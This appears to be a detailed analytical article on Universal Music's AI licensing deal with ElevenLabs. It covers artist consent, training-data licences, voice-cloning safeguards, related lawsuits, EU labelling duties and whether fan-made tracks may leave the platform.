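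An objection blocks only the fast procedure, so the Senate could still hold an ordinary vote. The House would also have to pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to introduce it again. If the bill became law, it would take effect 180 days later.

### The weaker position in the UK

In October 2025, Complete Music Update noted that publicity rights did not yet exist in UK law. A singer in the UK therefore had no general right to stop someone from imitating their voice, and would have to base any complaint on another area of law.

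The most likely candidate is passing off, which protects a person's commercial reputation from misrepresentation. Rihanna used it successfully against Topshop, which had sold T-shirts with her photograph on them. The courts accepted that some buyers would think she had approved the shirts. A singer might make a similar argument about a synthetic vocal, but the case would be much harder to win if the platform made clear that the singer had not taken part.

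British law gives performers more control over their actual performances. They have rights over recordings of them, and can object to a distortion that harms their reputation unless they have waived that right. A singer might therefore have a stronger claim over a distorted remix of a real vocal than over a convincing imitation. In the United States, the reverse is probably true.

Songwriters have clearer protection, because the owner of a composition controls arrangements of it and its writer can object to derogatory treatment unless they have waived that right. A contract may be the most useful protection for a UK singer worried about a synthetic voice. Universal's chief executive promised in an October 2025 memo that the company would not license a model that uses an artist's voice without the artist's consent.

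## How artists and songwriters agree to take part

Grainge's memo is the closest Universal has come to a public rule on what it means to "respect human artistry", the second principle in the ElevenLabs announcement. One practical test of that respect is who can refuse what. Universal has promised singers a veto over models that use their voices. Its promise about songs is harder to interpret, and it has made no clear promise that artists or songwriters can keep their work out of training.

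### Grainge's promise

Grainge sent the memo to Universal's staff on 13 October 2025, about two weeks before the Udio settlement and eleven months before the ElevenLabs agreement. Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG's AI policy* reproduces it in full. Grainge wrote that Universal "will NOT license any model" that uses an artist's voice, or generates new songs incorporating an artist's existing songs, unless the artist consents. He also promised that teams across the company would bring AI offers directly to artists and their representatives.

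The part about voices is fairly easy to apply. If the ElevenLabs platform lets fans generate a verse in a Universal singer's voice, the singer has to agree first. The part about songs is more ambiguous, because "an artist's existing songs" could mean the songs an artist performs or the songs they wrote. Johnny Cash recorded "Hurt", for example, but Trent Reznor wrote it. It is also unclear when a remix becomes a new song.

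Grainge returned to the subject on 21 May 2026, hours after Universal signed its deal with Spotify for AI covers and remixes. "Name and likeness, voice are all opt in," he said of that deal at an event in Los Angeles, according to Wieduwilt (2026), in *Lucian Grainge draws UMG's AI line*. He did not mention recordings or compositions, although the Spotify tool will use only songs from participating artists. His remark, made almost four months before the ElevenLabs announcement, is good evidence of Universal's general policy but does not establish what the ElevenLabs contract requires.

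Wieduwilt points out that Universal can opt its artists in or out of such a deal because it holds the rights. That is often true of recordings, but it should not be true of voices if Grainge keeps his word.

Complete Music Update was less impressed by the memo. It argued that Grainge had mainly confirmed the cases in which Universal's lawyers already knew they would need consent, since voice rights and publishing contracts probably require it. By naming only those cases, he implied that Universal would not ask about other uses, including training. Its later article, *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026), supports this reading, reporting that in June 2026 the majors were still not seeking general consent before they licensed music for training.

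The promise still has some value because Grainge made no exception for countries with weak voice rights, such as the UK. But the memo is an instruction to staff, so an artist probably could not sue Universal for ignoring it.

### The dispute over training

Universal presents licensing as a way to defend its artists. Michael Nash, its chief digital officer, calls the strategy "defense into offense": the company first opposes unlicensed use, then does business with developers who accept its conditions. Universal also hopes that defending artists' rights will create "a marketplace for ethical entrepreneurs", Nash said in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Michael Nash takes aim at ‘false narrative of artist replacement’*. He told Billboard in *UMG’s Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026) that Universal had to sue Suno and Udio, partly because they had trained on its library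 without seeking consent or offering a way to pay artists.

Licensing a whole catalogue at once is practical because training takes many recordings, and an AI company would much rather negotiate with one label than with thousands of performers, some of whom will never reply. Suppose a label writes to 1,000 artists, and 200 agree, 100 refuse and 700 do not answer. The AI company can train on the work of 200 artists under an opt-in rule, or 900 if the label treats silence as agreement.

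Labels also have a legal argument, since they usually own the recordings and can license them without asking the performers unless a contract says otherwise. Jason Boyarski, a music lawyer, said that some labels believe they "technically don't need special approvals to train", according to *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts* (Wieduwilt, 2026), which summarizes a Billboard investigation.

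Creators reply that labels should treat them the way labels want AI companies to treat labels. According to Music Business Worldwide, Annabella Coldrick, who runs the Music Managers Forum in the UK, asked labels and publishers for "the same courtesy" and told them, "These rights are not yours to sell." The comparison is legally imperfect, because a label that bought a recording has rights that an AI company copying it from YouTube does not.

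Creators have a better case when their contracts are old. A singer who signed in 1995 expected the label to sell CDs and license songs to films, and could hardly have set a price for training software that generates competing music. A court might still find that broad wording in the contract covers such training. But if Universal wants to show respect for artists, it could ask them even where it doesn't legally have to.

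Some newer contracts explicitly cover AI training. Billboard found that B1 Recordings, which Sony owns, had given itself "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use an artist's recordings in generative AI systems. The distributor Believe and the music company BMG had also put AI training rights in contracts. None of the three belongs to Universal. The manager Jimmy Hession objected to B1's clause and won his client, Paul Harris, the right to approve individual uses. That right does not apply if Sony gives an AI company a blanket licence to all or much of its catalogue.

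Accounts differ on whether Universal's deal with Udio lets artists and songwriters decide if their work is used for training. A source told Billboard that those who take part would earn money from both training and output, which suggests that opting in covers both. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the AI ethics nonprofit Fairly Trained, also expected Udio's licence to involve artists' and songwriters' permission. But Complete Music Update's *US musicians’ union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026) reported that the major music companies were "seemingly planning" to include their whole catalogues in Udio's training without consulting artists or writers.

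Udio may train on the whole catalogue but let fans work only with music from artists who opt in. ElevenLabs could do the same. A singer could then keep every song off the fan platform and later learn that their recordings had helped train the model behind it.

Session musicians may have even less say. The American Federation of Musicians, a union whose members play on many major-label recordings, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026 over their AI licences. It says the labels didn't pay the players or declare which recordings the licences cover. Both companies want the court to dismiss the case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. The ElevenLabs announcement mentions only artists and songwriters, so a guitarist who played a famous riff for a fee probably won't have a say in whether fans can remix it.

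### Choosing songs and uses

Universal and ElevenLabs have not said publicly exactly what they will ask artists and songwriters to agree to on the new platform. The best available guide is Starstruck, the fan app that Udio is developing under licences from Universal and others.

Artists may want to choose which of their songs are included. A singer might enjoy hearing fans remix a dance hit but hate hearing them remix a song about a parent's death. The simplest system, which would ask each artist once and add all of their music, would not allow that choice. Starstruck will draw on "specific opted-in artists and recordings", according to Music Business Worldwide, so Udio may let artists choose song by song. The ElevenLabs announcement refers to "tracks from participating artists", which could mean all of an artist's tracks or only a selection.

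Artists also need to choose between kinds of use. Starstruck has four modes, which Interspace Music's *Udio Details Upcoming AI Music Service, Starstruck* lists:

- Cover reinterprets a song in another style.
- Reimagine changes the composition but keeps the lyrics.
- Remix changes the genre or style of an existing recording.
- Create combines a fan's own lyrics with an artist's voice.

A singer might reasonably accept Remix, which starts from a real performance, but refuse Create, which could have them singing words they have never read. In *A New Era of Music*, Udio promised that artists would "set permissions for what and how you can create". Billboard's source said that fans would be able to use only the voices of Universal artists who had opted in. Complete Music Update (2025) reported that Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, had promised artists and songwriters a choice over the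 use of their names, images, likenesses and voices in new AI-generated songs. These companies seem to be moving towards seeking approval for each category of use, with a separate decision about the voice.

An artist with 150 songs and four modes to consider for each song would face 600 decisions. It would be easier to let artists set a general rule, such as allowing remixes but no synthetic vocals, and then list the exceptions.

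On ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace, companies can already request permission to use the voices of more than 25 well-known people, including Michael Caine, according to Music Business Worldwide. Approving each use can work when a business wants a voice for one advert, but it would be impractical for a popular fan app. If fans made 10,000 tracks a day from one star's music, the star would need about 83 hours to hear 30 seconds of each. The platform could reserve individual approval for rare cases, such as a fan-made track that the label wants to promote.

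The agreement also covers products that the companies have not yet described. The Trichordist's *The AI “License” That Isn’t*, a checklist from an artists' rights blog, warns that some AI licences add new features automatically once a majority of other rights holders have signed up. Under such a licence, an artist who agreed to closed-platform remixes could later find the service offering downloads. Venable suggests separate permissions for play on a closed platform, personal export, professional production and commercial use. If ElevenLabs followed that advice, it would have to ask artists again before expanding the service.

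### Co-writers and band members who disagree

The day after Universal announced the Udio deal, the Music Artists Coalition, an American group founded by the manager Irving Azoff, asked what would happen if the songwriters or performers on a track disagreed about AI training. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff* lists this among several questions that the coalition wanted answered before it would endorse the deal. Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* (2025) raises the same problem. (Jordan Bromley, a partner at Manatt, sits on the coalition's board, so these are not entirely independent voices.)

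The number of writers who must agree could matter more than how willing each writer is. For example, a song might have five writers, each with a 70% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The platform would get the song only 17% of the time if all five had to agree, 84% of the time if a simple majority were enough, and almost always if any one writer could agree for everyone.

The last rule is close to the American default for non-exclusive licences. It would add songs to the platform quickly, but a songwriter's refusal would have very little effect. The Trichordist explains that an AI company could use one co-owner's permission as a defence if another co-owner sued. Some agreements also require the signer to promise that nobody else's consent is needed, which could involve co-writers who have never seen the contract.

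Billboard reported that ElevenLabs avoided the problem in its 2025 licences with Merlin and Kobalt by initially accepting only artists and songwriters whose recordings and compositions the licensors fully controlled. A similar restriction on the Universal platform would exclude many recent hits, because they often have several writers and publishers. If Grainge's promise applies to everyone who wrote a song, it seems to suggest that all of them would have to agree, but the memo does not mention co-writers.

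Bands have a similar problem. A singer who left ten years ago may still have a veto over the use of their voice under Grainge's promise, but that veto might not let them stop the other members from allowing fans to remix the band's recordings.

### Limits on what fans can make

An artist who agrees to a synthetic vocal will probably want to limit what fans can make it sing. Udio says Starstruck will restrict the content of songs in Create mode. When describing its Warner deal, Udio also promises participating musicians "safeguards and usage guardrails".

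ElevenLabs could check a fan's lyrics before generating any audio. It might ban sexual or racist lyrics for everyone and let each artist ban other subjects, such as elections, religion or alcohol. A simple word filter would make mistakes. If a singer banned political songs, the filter might block a joke about voting on a television talent show but miss an attack on an unnamed politician.

Mashups are even harder, because a fan can offend people without writing anything. Someone could put the vocals from a murder ballad over the music from a children's song, and a filter that checked each song separately would find nothing wrong. The platform would need to check the combination, and artists would need a quick way to have a track removed.

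The contract should also specify what happens when these checks fail. The Trichordist warns of licences that excuse failures that are "inadvertent" and "de minimis" (accidental and trivial). A singer might not consider one fake campaign song trivial, especially if thousands of fans heard it before ElevenLabs took it down.

Venable argues that a trustworthy system has to enforce an artist's refusal as well as their consent. If fans can upload their own files, ElevenLabs could use acoustic fingerprints to recognise recordings by artists who have refused. Fingerprints would not identify a new vocal that only sounds like one of those artists. To detect that kind of vocal, the company would need software that compares voices, and would have to decide how much resemblance to allow.

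### Artists who have died

Grainge's memo requires an artist's consent but does not discuss artists who have died. An estate that controls the relevant rights, as Cash's trust does for his voice, could presumably consent on the artist's behalf.

An estate may not know what the artist would have wanted. It could allow remixes, which use performances the artist chose to give, but refuse new synthetic vocals, which attribute performances to someone who can no longer object. Universal could also ask living artists now whether fans may use their voices after they die, so their heirs don't have to guess.

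The companies have not said whether the music platform will include dead artists. ElevenLabs is likely to face the question at some point. The Next Web has reported that the company's technology is being used to recreate the voice of Stan Lee, the late Marvel Comics writer, for digital cameos.

### Changing one's mind

Artists may want to leave the platform after a bad experience or a change of management, or because they have changed their minds. Manatt advises them to track how their priorities change as the market develops. How fully they can leave depends on what ElevenLabs has done with their music.

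Removing a song from the list that fans can remix is easy. If the platform stores a separate profile of a singer's voice, ElevenLabs can delete that too. Training is much harder to reverse. Every recording slightly changes the same set of numbers inside the model, so engineers cannot simply delete one artist's contribution.

The Trichordist describes a licence that requires the company to retrain its model only a limited number of times a year, say twice. If that happened every January and July, an artist who withdrew in February would wait about five months for a new model. The blog also questions whether retraining would remove the artist's work at all. That seems too pessimistic if engineers start from scratch without those recordings, but if they only adjust the existing model, some of the recordings' influence could remain. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries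 to remove the influence of particular data without a full retraining, but it may not erase every trace.

ElevenLabs could avoid much of the difficulty by training its model on other music and using participating artists' recordings only when a fan picks one. If an artist then withdrew, little would remain except the tracks fans had already made. The platform would need a rule on whether to delete those tracks, hide them from other users or leave them alone.

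If ElevenLabs trains on participating artists' work, the consent form should explain when a withdrawal takes effect and how long a model already trained on their work can stay in use. A fixed term would also help, because an artist who had agreed for one year could reconsider when the year ended instead of having to withdraw.

### What creators' organisations want

Thirty-one organisations representing artists, songwriters and their managers published an open letter, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* (2026), on 22 June. They complained that major labels and publishers were sending artists letters "informing them that they will be opted in" by default. The wording is confusing, because opting in normally means making a choice. The signatories object to labels making that choice for artists and then telling them about it.

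This sounds very different from the direct, personal offers that Grainge described, but both accounts could be true if a label asks stars about their voices and only notifies everyone about training. Music Week (2026) reported a similar complaint, that labels and publishers often seek consent for the voice but not for the music itself. The signatories did not single out Universal or publish examples of the letters, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is or which companies do it.

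The organisations want consent to be specific and active. They want companies to explain which rights and uses a request covers, how long permission lasts and how to withdraw it. They also say that artists should be able to refuse without a penalty, and that labels should not make AI rights a condition of a new contract. That last demand matters most to new artists, because someone with no other offers cannot turn down a contract as easily as a star can.

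The IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, replied that its members had sued infringers and developed licences to make sure artists and songwriters were paid. Complete Music Update pointed out that the reply did not address whether labels should ask artists first.

The Council of Music Makers, which brings together five British creators' organisations, welcomed Grainge's commitments on voice and likeness but found them insufficient. *Action Required*, the council's response to the Udio deal and Spotify's AI plans, demanded explicit consent before a label includes anyone's music in an AI licence. The council wants creators to control both training and output. Complete Music Update reported that Music Creators North America, a coalition of songwriters' and composers' groups, also called for creator consent after the Udio announcement.

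Others were more positive about the Udio deal. Newton-Rex called it "a huge win for Universal" and for the music industry. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents copyright owners and individual creators, described it as a win for Universal's artists and songwriters too. The Music Artists Coalition was "cautiously optimistic", but its executive director, Ron Gubitz, said taking part without fair pay would be "just permission".

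Universal itself wants artists to take part, because a fan platform without popular music would struggle to attract subscribers. Nash told Billboard that Universal did not expect to have "a very compelling pitch" to artists if users could take AI tracks off a service and compete with the artists elsewhere. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio's licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* reports that Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, also believes most artists and rights holders will need "a highly controlled ecosystem" to feel comfortable.

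None of these organisations appears to have commented publicly on the ElevenLabs agreement. The announcement leaves out most of the information they asked for in June, so they have little to assess. Universal may be giving artists those details privately when it invites them to join.

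## Training data, voice cloning and the promise to build responsibly

ElevenLabs will make the software, so it is mainly the one that must follow the companies' first principle, that AI music "should be built responsibly". The best evidence of what that might mean in practice is how ElevenLabs has obtained music and voices so far.

### The licences with Merlin and Kobalt

ElevenLabs trained the basic version of Eleven Music on production music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’*. Composers write production music for adverts, television and online video. It is much easier to license than a pop hit because one company often controls both the recording and the composition. Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* reported that a deal with the licensing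 platform SourceAudio gave ElevenLabs access to millions of songs already cleared for AI training. SourceAudio's conditions for such licences include a ban on directly replicating its songs.

The agreements with Merlin and Kobalt, which ElevenLabs announced on 5 August 2025, were for a later model, Eleven Music Pro, which it planned to release within months. Merlin's independent labels and distributors, with about 15% of the recorded music market, could supply recordings, and Kobalt, with more than a million songs, could supply compositions.

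Both licences are opt-in. Billboard reported that Merlin's members and Kobalt's songwriters could choose to let ElevenLabs train on their work in exchange for royalties. But Merlin's members are companies, so a singer on an independent label may depend on the label to ask them before it opts in.

Initially, the licensors had to control a song fully. Kobalt needed all of the composition's mechanical rights, which cover copying it, and Merlin had to have cleared the matching recording. A song by one Kobalt writer and one Universal writer would therefore have stayed out of the training data, even if both writers wanted it included.

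Kobalt's licence is worldwide and lasts two years, so it will end in August 2027 if it began when it was announced. It is unclear whether ElevenLabs would then have to stop using any model trained on Kobalt's songs, or could keep selling it but not train new ones on them. The length of Merlin's licence is not public, but a source told Billboard that its safeguards and method of payment were similar to Kobalt's.

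Kobalt also obtained a "most favoured nation" clause, which entitles it to any better terms that ElevenLabs gives a record company. Universal's agreement might trigger it, unless the clause covers only Eleven Music and not a separate fan platform.

### The promised safeguards

Kobalt told its songwriters that Eleven Music's output would contain no lyrics, song titles, names of artists, songwriters, publishers or labels, or "identifiable soundalikes". ElevenLabs would use watermarks (signals hidden in the audio) and fingerprints to monitor how people used the output. An outside company acceptable to both sides would detect and block copyrighted material.

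ElevenLabs included some of these limits in its user terms. In August 2025 the terms banned prompts containing the name of any living or dead artist or songwriter, the title of any song or album, or a distinctive part of a song's lyrics. They also banned imitating a recording artist's voice in a way likely to mislead people.

A ban on artists' names in prompts is easy to get around. Someone could ask for an elderly baritone with a cracked voice, singing slowly about regret over an acoustic guitar, and get something close to Johnny Cash without typing his name. To keep its promise about soundalikes, ElevenLabs has to check the finished audio as well as the prompt.

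These safeguards suit the product that Kobalt described to its writers, a library of custom background music for brands, studios and social media. The Universal platform needs nearly the opposite rules. A fan who wants to remix a hit has to be able to name it, and the result will probably contain its lyrics. If the platform offers synthetic copies of participating singers' voices, they will be meant to be recognizable. ElevenLabs will therefore have to permit for participating artists what it forbids for everyone else, and reliably distinguish the two groups.

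### Believe and the claim of "only licensed data"

Believe confirmed its licence on 30 April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*. It disclosed much less than Kobalt had told its writers. Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks* that AI platforms must be properly licensed and "need to compensate artists fairly for training". He did not say how long the ElevenLabs licence lasts or whether artists could refuse. Some of Believe's contracts include AI training rights, so some of its artists may have agreed when they signed, perhaps without thinking much about it.

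ElevenLabs has made stronger claims about its training data than these licences alone can prove. In April its music strategy lead, Derek Cournoyer, called its music model "fully licensed". When the company later launched Music v2, Mulliner wrote that it was "trained only on licensed data", Chowdhry reports in *ElevenLabs Introduces Music v2 With Advanced Genre Switching*. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* reported the same claim and linked part of the data to Believe.

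ElevenLabs has since removed that wording from its website. *Introducing Music v2* now describes the model as "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers", a phrase the company had already used for the first Eleven Music in 2025. This description could be true of a model trained partly on unlicensed music, whereas a single unlicensed recording in the training data would disprove the original claim. The change is not evidence that ElevenLabs used anything without permission, and it could equally be a routine edit by someone who preferred the older slogan.

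Even "only licensed data" would not mean that every singer had agreed, because labels can often license recordings without asking.

Outsiders have no easy way to test any of this. Universal and the other labels got to search Suno's training data by suing it. As a partner, Universal could negotiate something better, such as a list of every recording ElevenLabs used and the licence for each one, with an independent auditor to check the list against the files. Artists would have more reason to trust the promise to build responsibly if the companies published the auditor's conclusions, even if they kept the list confidential.

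### Universal's music and ElevenLabs' general models

Neither company has said publicly whether ElevenLabs may train its general music models on Universal's catalogue. ElevenLabs' promise to offer the fan platform separately from its other music products doesn't rule this out. Universal's insistence on responsibly trained models doesn't either, because a general model trained under licence could count as responsibly trained.

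There is some reason to think Universal would have refused. ElevenLabs sells music from its general models for adverts, videos and other commercial work. In August 2025 Staniszewski told an interviewer that he wanted the company's music to be licensed and to come with a "broad commercial license to use it". Universal wants AI tracks to stay inside the services that make them, and by agreeing it would have helped train a product whose music customers use elsewhere.

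On the other hand, Staniszewski said in the same interview, while talking about Eleven Music, that he would "love to work with" all three major labels. Better recordings would presumably improve Eleven Music. A clear statement from either company would be much stronger evidence than my interpretation, and artists deciding whether to join should ask for one.

### How ElevenLabs checks and blocks voices

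The Next Web pointed out that Universal spent part of 2023 getting an AI-generated fake of two of its artists removed from streaming services. Universal has now licensed music to ElevenLabs, a company best known for cloning voices. ElevenLabs' *Safety* outlines how the company tries to prevent abuse at several stages.

ElevenLabs vets customers when they sign up and blocks attempts to clone voices it considers high-risk, including those of celebrities. An earlier version of its policy called these ["no-go voices"]. For its most faithful cloning tool, Professional Voice Cloning, it also verifies that the customer is allowed to use the voice, through a technological check it has called voiceCAPTCHA.

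In checks of this kind, the customer usually reads out a sentence chosen on the spot. Software then compares that reading with the uploaded recordings and allows the clone if the voices match. Someone who had only downloaded a stranger's podcast would fail, because the podcast wouldn't contain the sentence. A determined fraudster might still pass by generating the sentence with another company's clone of the voice.

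ElevenLabs promises this check for the professional tool. It also sells Instant Voice Cloning, which needs much less audio, but it makes no similar promise for that tool in its safety policy. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed products from ElevenLabs and five competitors and concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Consumer Reports' announcement does not name the four. The report recommended that companies add a technical way to confirm that the speaker consents.

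A voice check is a poor fit for the Universal platform because it can show that a singer was at the microphone, but not that the singer agreed to let fans write new lyrics for a copy of their voice. To confirm that agreement, ElevenLabs needs a record of what each artist signed and software that checks the record each time a fan makes a request.

After customers start generating audio, ElevenLabs looks for abuse with automated classifiers, human reviewers and its own investigations. The public can also report content. The company bans persistent or serious offenders and refers illegal activity to the police. It concedes that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones.

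### Marking and detecting AI audio

ElevenLabs supports C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of a file's origin to the file. A player that reads the record can show the listener that AI made the audio. The record is stored in the file, so if someone plays the track through a speaker and records it on a phone, the new file won't have it. A watermark hidden in the audio is more likely to survive, although heavy editing or compression can damage it.

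When no label survives, people can try to recognise AI audio by its sound. ElevenLabs offers a free classifier that estimates whether its own software made a clip. In January 2024, the security company Pindrop cleaned up a fake recording of President Biden's voice, and the classifier rated it an 84% match with ElevenLabs' technology, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). ElevenLabs banned the account responsible. The classifier worked, but only after the fake had spread. It is also a speech classifier, and singing mixed with instruments is harder to analyse than one person talking.

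Small error rates become a problem at the scale of a streaming service. Ladegaillerie says that Believe's detection tools, which try to identify the AI model behind a track, are "99% reliable". In April, the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of all deliveries. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the other 95,000 or so, about 950 musicians' tracks would be mislabelled as AI-generated every day. A mark that ElevenLabs adds when it makes a track is therefore more useful than a guess made afterwards, and the fan platform will be able to add one to everything made there.

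### The marketplace for famous voices

ElevenLabs opened its Iconic Marketplace, where companies request approval to use a famous voice, in November 2025. The marketplace includes living people such as Michael Caine and the estates of Maya Angelou and Alan Turing, and ElevenLabs generates the audio only if the person or estate agrees. Universal could copy this process for its own artists' estates.

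Staniszewski called the marketplace "a true breakthrough for ethical sourcing and licensing of celebrity content", Music Business Worldwide reported. Participants have unusually tight control, but the marketplace covers only the voices that customers can choose by name. It does not reveal whose recordings ElevenLabs used to train the underlying speech models, and most of the legal trouble has been over that training.

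### The voice actors' lawsuit

Audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued ElevenLabs in Delaware in August 2024. They alleged that the company had used their narrations without their knowledge or consent to create "Bella" and "Adam", two of the default voices on its platform. They claimed that these voices reproduced their timbre, accent and manner of speaking.

The two sides settled on confidential terms. Music Business Worldwide dates the settlement to November 2025, but lawyers in the later Illinois case date it to August. No court decided whether the allegations were true, and a company may settle a claim it thinks is wrong because fighting it would cost more. We don't know whether ElevenLabs paid the narrators or changed how it makes voices.

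### The Illinois voiceprint case

Seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed a proposed class action against ElevenLabs in Chicago on 11 May 2026. They include the broadcaster Carol Marin and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. They allege that ElevenLabs collected their published recordings and extracted a voiceprint from each, a mathematical description of the features that make a voice recognisable. They say the company then built those voiceprints into its speech models without asking, telling or paying them.

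The plaintiffs rely mainly on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) cites the Iconic Marketplace as proof that ElevenLabs knows how to get consent. It accuses the company of seeking consent from celebrities "it could not avoid asking" while ignoring working professionals.

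That comparison is effective, but it skips a step, because selling a recognisable copy of Michael Caine's voice is different from training a model on many speakers to produce speech in general. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that such training involves voiceprints at all. Meisel (2026) reports in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* that industry experts think the case may depend on whether the data can identify a person. In *When a voice becomes data*, Yelovets also asks whether the company collected or controlled the data and where it did so, which matters because the law is an Illinois one.

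A lot of money could depend on the answers. The statute allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The plaintiffs argue that they can recover separately under five of its provisions, for a total of up to $25,000 per person. For a class of 1,000, the maximum would be $25 million. Settlements can be far smaller. In 2023, Whole Foods paid $300,000 to settle voiceprint claims by 330 warehouse workers, or about $900 per worker before any legal fees.

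The plaintiffs also want the court to make ElevenLabs identify the sources of its voice data and destroy or retrain the models involved. This could matter more to Universal than the damages. The complaint names ElevenLabs' speech models, not its music models, but the companies have not said which models will produce the "personalized vocal experiences". If the fan platform used a disputed speech model, an order to retrain it could interrupt the service. Universal's lawyers may well have asked for a guarantee about this.

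When the plaintiffs sued, neither ElevenLabs nor the other companies facing similar suits responded to Meisel's request for comment. The same lawyers had filed nine suits that week, including cases against Google, Meta and Amazon. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August that Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss theirs. The ElevenLabs case was still active when the Universal agreement came out on 10 September, and on 20 October Yelovets described the allegations in all nine suits as unproven.

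The complaint closely resembles the dispute over Universal's own licences, which is uncomfortable for musicians. In both, companies ask famous people for permission before using their voices, while less famous people say nobody asked them about training.

### European rules on labelling

If ElevenLabs offers the platform in the European Union, it will also have to comply with the AI Act, regardless of what Universal has licensed. Two duties in Article 50 are relevant here, and they apply to different people.

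The first obligation falls on the provider, the company that supplies the AI system. It must mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form so that software can detect that AI generated or altered it. The marking must be as reliable as is technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt. ElevenLabs might be able to use that exemption for a tool that makes a song slightly faster, but not for one that generates a new verse in a singer's voice.

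The second duty falls on deployers, who use the system in a professional capacity and must disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles a real person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. The duty is lighter for evidently artistic work, where the deployer can disclose the AI's involvement in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. For a song, a line in the credits might be enough. Someone who makes a track at home for fun is not a deployer under the Act, but a label that used the track's cloned vocal to promote an artist probably would be.

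These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers more time to add the machine-readable marks, but only for systems on the market before that date. That extension appears to have ended on 2 December 2026. The fan platform had not launched by August, so it would probably have needed to mark its output from its first day.

Universal cannot waive the labelling rules, because they protect listeners, who are not party to the copyright licence or the singer's consent. A copyright licence is a song owner's promise not to sue over a use it has approved, and a singer's consent does the same for their voice. Even if the label, the publishers and the singer had all approved a fan's track, a stranger who heard it could still believe that the singer had recorded it.

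## Whether fan-made tracks can leave the platform and who owns them

Universal and ElevenLabs don't say in their announcement who will own fan-made tracks or what fans will be allowed to do with them. Someone who turns a Universal hit into a country song might keep it in their account, send a friend a link, download the file, upload it to Spotify or try to sell it. Where fans can share a track matters because it can mislead strangers only if it reaches them.

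Two earlier deals show the main options. Universal's October 2025 agreement with Udio keeps tracks on the service, while Warner's November 2025 agreement with Suno lets paying users take songs elsewhere.

| What a user can do | Udio | Suno: own song, paid plan | Suno: remix of another user's song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play it on the service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share it | Apparently only within the service | Yes, by link | Yes, by link |
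| Download it | No | Yes, up to a monthly limit | Yes, within the same limit |
| Upload it to Spotify | No | Yes, once downloaded | No, personal use only |
| Sell it | No | Yes, once downloaded | No |

### Universal's case for a closed platform

When Udio turned off downloads, it gave users 48 hours to retrieve their existing tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’*. Warner accepted similar restrictions when it settled with Udio in November.

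Removing the download button does little on its own to prevent copying, because a browser has to receive the audio to play it, and free programs can save what it receives. In July 2026 Udio chose the company BuyDRM to protect its streams, as Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reported. Digital rights management (DRM) encrypts the audio, and a server gives the key only to approved apps or browsers that play the track without giving the listener an ordinary file. This stops casual copying, but a fan can still record the track by holding a phone up to a speaker.

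Universal's Michael Nash explained the reasons for these restrictions in January 2026. He argued that fans should be able to interact deeply with artists' music on an AI service without posting the results on social media and streaming services. Otherwise, they "use artists' content and their brand" to make tracks that compete with those artists elsewhere.

If a fan makes a dance version of a ballad and uploads it to Spotify with the singer's name in the title, someone searching for the ballad might play the fan's version instead. The singer would lose a stream to a track that attracted listeners only because of the singer's song and fame. Nash told Rolling Stone that Suno's approach risked "direct cannibalisation" of artists.

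Fan versions circulating outside a label's control can also help an artist. In early 2024 Universal took its music off TikTok for about three months during a licensing dispute. Olivia Rodrigo, a Universal artist, used fan-made remixes of her songs that were still on the app, as Billboard's Kristin Robinson pointed out to Nash. A short TikTok clip is a poorer substitute for the original than a full-length version on Spotify, so Nash could be right about streaming services but too strict about social media.

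Universal has licensed Spotify's own planned tool for covers and remixes, so it doesn't object to all fan versions on Spotify. It seems to object to versions that come from elsewhere, without an agreement on what fans may make or how the artist gets paid.

### Warner's agreement with Suno

Warner announced in November 2025 that Suno users would need a paid account to download audio, and that paying users would have monthly limits but could buy more downloads. Suno introduced the limits on 3 September 2026. Subscribers on its Pro plan, at $8 to $10 a month, can now download 20 songs a month, and those on Premier, at $24 to $30, can download 60. Neither group had a limit before, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*.

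Free Suno users got seven lifetime downloads, although Warner had said they would get none. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits* (2026), a guide from a rival music generator, says that only people who opened their accounts before 3 September get all seven. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* says that a song and all its stems count as one download, and that users on every plan can still share any song by link.

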